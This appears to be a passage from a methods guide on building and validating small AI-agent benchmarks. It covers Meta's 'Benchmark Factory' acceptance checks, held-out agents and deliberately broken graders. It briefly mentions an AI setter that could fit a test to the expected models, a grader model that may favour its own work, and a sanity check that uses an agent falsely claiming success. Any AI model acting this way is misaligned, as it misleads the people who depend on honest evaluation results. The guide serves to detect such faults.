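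The last method in the table is safer because it starts from the new model's own average. Suppose a model solves 60% of 50 random items from a benchmark of 1,000. A regression on past models' results predicts that it will solve 60% of those 50 items but only 55% of the other 950. The sample was evidently a little too easy, so the method subtracts 0.95 × 5 points, where 0.95 is the share of items outside the sample, and estimates 55.25%. If the past results are useless for predicting the new model, the regression makes the same prediction for every item, so the correction is zero and the estimate is the plain average. The method beat the plain average on 18 of the 19 benchmarks with stronger models, but its advantage was small and almost disappeared with 200 items.

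Zhang, Dorner and Hardt conclude that no method beats a plain average over twice as many random items. Their figures support this for stronger models, where 100 random items gave an error of 3.1 points, but not for similar models. There, 100 random items gave an error of 3.3 points, while the best methods gave errors of 2.7 to 3.0 points with only 50 items.

They measured errors in scores, and a ranking can still be correct if the method underestimates every strong model by the same amount. But strong agents are also harder to rank, because items of medium difficulty for the pool are easy for them. In the Rasch model, two agents one unit apart in ability solve an item 62% and 38% of the time if its difficulty lies midway between their abilities, but 98% and 95% if their abilities are four and three units above it. By the formula for independent samples, telling the two agents apart takes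 61 items in the first case and about 570 in the second.

A new agent may not only score higher than the pool but also succeed and fail on different items. Zhang, Dorner and Hardt measured the similarity of two models by how often they succeed or fail on the same items, beyond what their accuracies would produce by chance. If two models each solve 70% of items, they will agree on 58% by chance. If they agree on 79%, which is halfway from 58% to 100%, their similarity is 0.5. For nearly every method except the plain average, errors were larger when the new model was less similar to the past models.

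### How Meta decides whether to accept a benchmark

*Benchmark Factory* (Shahidi, Poon and colleagues, 2026) describes an acceptance procedure that Meta used for benchmarks of its own coding work. The setter, an AI agent, searches for code changes that the company's engineers have already made. The solver gets the title and summary of a change and the code from before the change. Where no suitable tests exist, GPT-5.5 compares the solver's work with the engineers' and scores it from 0 to 100, and the solver passes if the score reaches a threshold.

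The setter runs four models on each draft benchmark, and the draft has to pass two checks:

- Order: Claude Opus 4.7 is in the top tier, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 are in the middle, and Opus 4.5 is at the bottom. Every model must pass at least 5 percentage points more tasks than each model in a lower tier. The two middle models may finish in either order.
- Difficulty: every model must pass between 10% and 85% of the tasks.

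A setter that keeps revising until four models score in the expected order could easily fit the test to those four models. The procedure therefore restricts what the setter may change, and in what order. The setter first rewrites the search for suitable code changes, then alters how the tasks are presented, fixes technical faults, removes individual tasks only if they are defective, and changes the pass threshold last. The grader and the expected order stay fixed unless evidence from outside the draft justifies a change. After five failed rounds, the draft goes to a human, and a human also reviews every acceptance.

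In one case, Opus 4.7 passed 70% of the tasks and Sonnet 4.6 passed 68%, a gap smaller than the required margin. The setter then began to require larger changes, of three to six files and at least 50 lines, which meant replacing 81 of the 96 tasks. On the revised set, Opus 4.7 passed 67% and Sonnet 4.6 passed 59%.

Another fifth of the tasks is held out, and the setter may not use it for repairs or acceptance. On these tasks, the top model stayed above the bottom one in every recorded case, but only one of three benchmarks kept the full order of models with the required margins. This is not surprising, since each group had only 21 to 24 tasks.

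#### Results with unseen agents

Shahidi and colleagues then froze the five accepted benchmarks, drew new tasks by the same rules, and ran agents that had played no part in building them. GPT-5.5 passed 65.8% of 552 tasks and GPT-5.4 passed 60.5%. The 95% interval for the difference is 1.6 to 8.9 percentage points. Opus 4.7 passed 60.6% at high reasoning effort and 54.4% at low effort. The researchers had specified beforehand which score they expected to be higher in each comparison.

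The GPT result is less certain for three reasons. GPT-5.5 was also the grader, so it may have favoured its own work. More of GPT-5.4's runs than GPT-5.5's ended without output, and counting only the tasks on which both models produced a solution reduces the difference to 3.9 points. Without one of the five benchmarks, the difference falls to 3.4 points and is no longer significant at the 5% level (p = 0.07). The effort comparison avoids the problem of a model grading its own work against another's, because the same Claude model did the work at both settings.

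Even taken at face value, both results support the procedure more than they support any single benchmark. The width of the interval implies that the two GPT models disagreed on about 19% of tasks. At that rate, the formula for paired comparisons gives a requirement of about 530 tasks to detect a 5.3-point difference reliably, but each of the new task pools had between 42 and 150.

#### Results with deliberately broken benchmarks

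Shahidi and colleagues also tested how often luck would produce the expected order and let a bad benchmark pass the check. They treated four runs of Opus 4.7 at different effort settings as four models and, for each task, shuffled which "model" got which result. This keeps the difficulty of the tasks but removes any real order between the models. In simulations with 96 tasks, at most 0.22% of the shuffled benchmarks passed, and at most 1.4% passed within five attempts. With a margin of 3 points instead of 5, the figure for five attempts rose to between 3.3% and 4.9%. These simulations draw tasks at random, so they don't cover a setter that deliberately repairs a draft until it passes, and the evidence on that comes from the tests on unseen agents.

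They also made a benchmark of trivial code changes and regraded one set of solutions in several faulty ways.

| Version | Pass rates (top; middle two; bottom) | Main reason for rejection |
|---|---|---|
| Real grader | 73%; 65%, 71%; 64% | Margins too small |
| Trivial code changes | 95%; 91%, 93%; 91% | Too easy |
| Solutions compared with the wrong reference | 0% for all four | Too hard |
| Grader sees only the solver's own account | 96%; 94%, 96%; 90% | Too easy |
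| Grader sees no reference solution | 100%; 98%, 100%; 90% | Too easy |
| Score depends only on length | 65%; 54%, 58%; 54% | Wrong order |
| Pass threshold of 10 out of 100 | 100%; 98%, 98%; 98% | Too easy |

The original rules rejected the real grader too, because this run had only 52 tasks and two of the five gaps between tiers were under 5 points. Before regrading, the researchers had agreed on a looser rule that also used the order of the average scores. Under that rule, the real grader passed and all the broken ones failed. The order of the scores was needed because, on pass rates alone, the grader that looked only at length met the margin for three of the five pairs, as many as the real one.

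The grader that was given only the solver's account of its work ranked all five pairs correctly by average score and failed only because its scores were too high. With a pass threshold of exactly 94, it would have been accepted. This is a good reason to let the setter move the threshold only as a last resort.

#### Faults that the checks miss

Three engineers reviewed a random sample of 30 tasks, with one engineer per task. They rated 15 tasks good, nine acceptable and six poor. Of 58 verdicts by the grader, they considered 40 correct, 13 arguable and five wrong. In all five wrong verdicts, the grader failed a solution for lacking details that the task description did not mention. Such a fault can lower every model's pass rate by a similar amount. The models' ranking and the difficulty then still look right, so only someone who reads the tasks will notice the fault.

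The expected order may also be wrong. Meta rejected one draft because it kept ranking the bottom model above a middle one. The bottom model had been replaced by the time a new draft passed, so nobody found out whether the rejected draft was faulty or the original bottom model was better than the middle one at that group's work. Rejecting every draft that breaks the expected order may therefore discard a result the team needs. Meta addresses this by putting close models in the same tier, as it did after Sonnet 4.6 performed at least as well as Opus 4.6 under three graders and a check that ran the code.

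Technical failures can look like differences in ability. In the first benchmark, Opus 4.5 scored 0% because someone had entered an invalid model name. The setter mistook this for weakness and lowered the pass threshold from 80 to 60, and Meta later had to withdraw its acceptance of the benchmark. The setter now has to check that the runs worked before interpreting any score.

### A test plan for a small set

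Most of these checks also suit a builder with a 50-item test and a modest budget. The builder should set the held-out agents aside before the setter sees any results. These agents should include one stronger than any in the pool, one from a family the pool lacks, and one with different surrounding software. It also helps to include one model at both a low and a high reasoning setting, since it is fairly predictable which will score higher. The settings should be well apart, because Meta found no gain from raising Opus 4.7 from high to extra-high effort.

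*EVALBUILDER* holds out three agents, which is too few. A random ordering of three agents gets all three pairs right one time in six. With five agents, a random ordering gets all ten pairs right one time in 120, and at least nine right one time in 24. Passing this test rules out a useless set, but it doesn't show that the set can separate two agents that perform similarly.

A builder who can't set aside five agents for testing can instead leave out each agent in turn, repeat the whole selection without it, and test the resulting set on it. This takes little extra work when the setter only selects existing items, but a setter that writes new items must do another full round of drafting for each agent left out, so a fixed held-out group is more practical. That group can be used for only one final test, because if the builder revises the set after seeing the results, those agents have helped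 shape it.

Before the final test, the builder should write down the expected order of any pairs of agents that are already well understood, the smallest difference that will count, the number of runs, and how many drafts may be tried. The grader, prompts, surrounding software, answer-length limit and the company that serves each model should also stay fixed. The Decoder reports that GLM-4.6 scored around 80% on a set of hard science questions through some providers and below 40% through others, partly because of cut-off answers and wrongly transmitted settings. The builder also needs a rule for runs that end without an answer. Counting them as failures is reasonable if the agent caused the problem, but not if the provider did.

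The following broken versions take little work to try, especially if the builder has saved all the agents' answers. Meta hadn't saved them and had to run its models again.

| Version | Result to expect |
|---|---|
| Agents' results shuffled within each item | Passes the order check in fewer than 5% of simulations |
| Only very easy items | Fails the difficulty check |
| Answer keys swapped between items | Scores fall to the level of guessing |
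| Score based only on answer length | Gives a worse order than the real scorer |
| An agent that does nothing and claims success | Scores zero |
| The reference answers, submitted as an agent's work | Score close to 100% |

If the real test and a broken one give similar results, the builder should suspect the number of items as well as the scorer. Meta had this problem with 52 tasks.

#### When to rebuild

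Ndzomga recommends keeping a reduced set fixed, occasionally running new agents on the full benchmark, and choosing the tasks again if rho falls below 0.75. That limit is lenient. By a standard approximation, it corresponds to about 22% of agent pairs in the wrong order, and the overlap between the small set and the full benchmark inflates rho. A builder who needs the set to choose between similar agents should set a higher limit.

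The estimate of rho is also noisy. With ten agents, a set whose true rho is 0.9 can easily give an estimate anywhere from 0.6 to 0.98, so one low value is a reason to run more agents on the full benchmark before rebuilding the set.

Some warning signs are visible without a full run. A sudden jump in pass rates on the medium-difficulty items means that the set has become too easy for new agents, and Ndzomga advises a full run when this happens. If the leading agents all pass more than about 85% of the items, their scores have little room to differ. Another warning sign is a new agent whose pattern of successes and failures is unlike that of any agent in the pool, even if its score is ordinary.

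Changing the grader requires a smaller fix. On two other benchmarks built by Meta's system, a grader from another company ranked the agents in the same order but gave scores about 11.5 points higher. When this happens, the builder can regrade some old answers to check that the order still holds, then keep the items and reset the pass threshold.

A test written from scratch may have no full benchmark to check against. Instead, the builder can have the setter write a new set to the same specification every few months and run several recent agents on both the new set and the original. If the two sets give different results for agents that used to be clearly separated, at least one set needs to be revised. Once the builder has used the held-out agents to decide what to change, the rebuilt set needs to be tested on new held-out agents.
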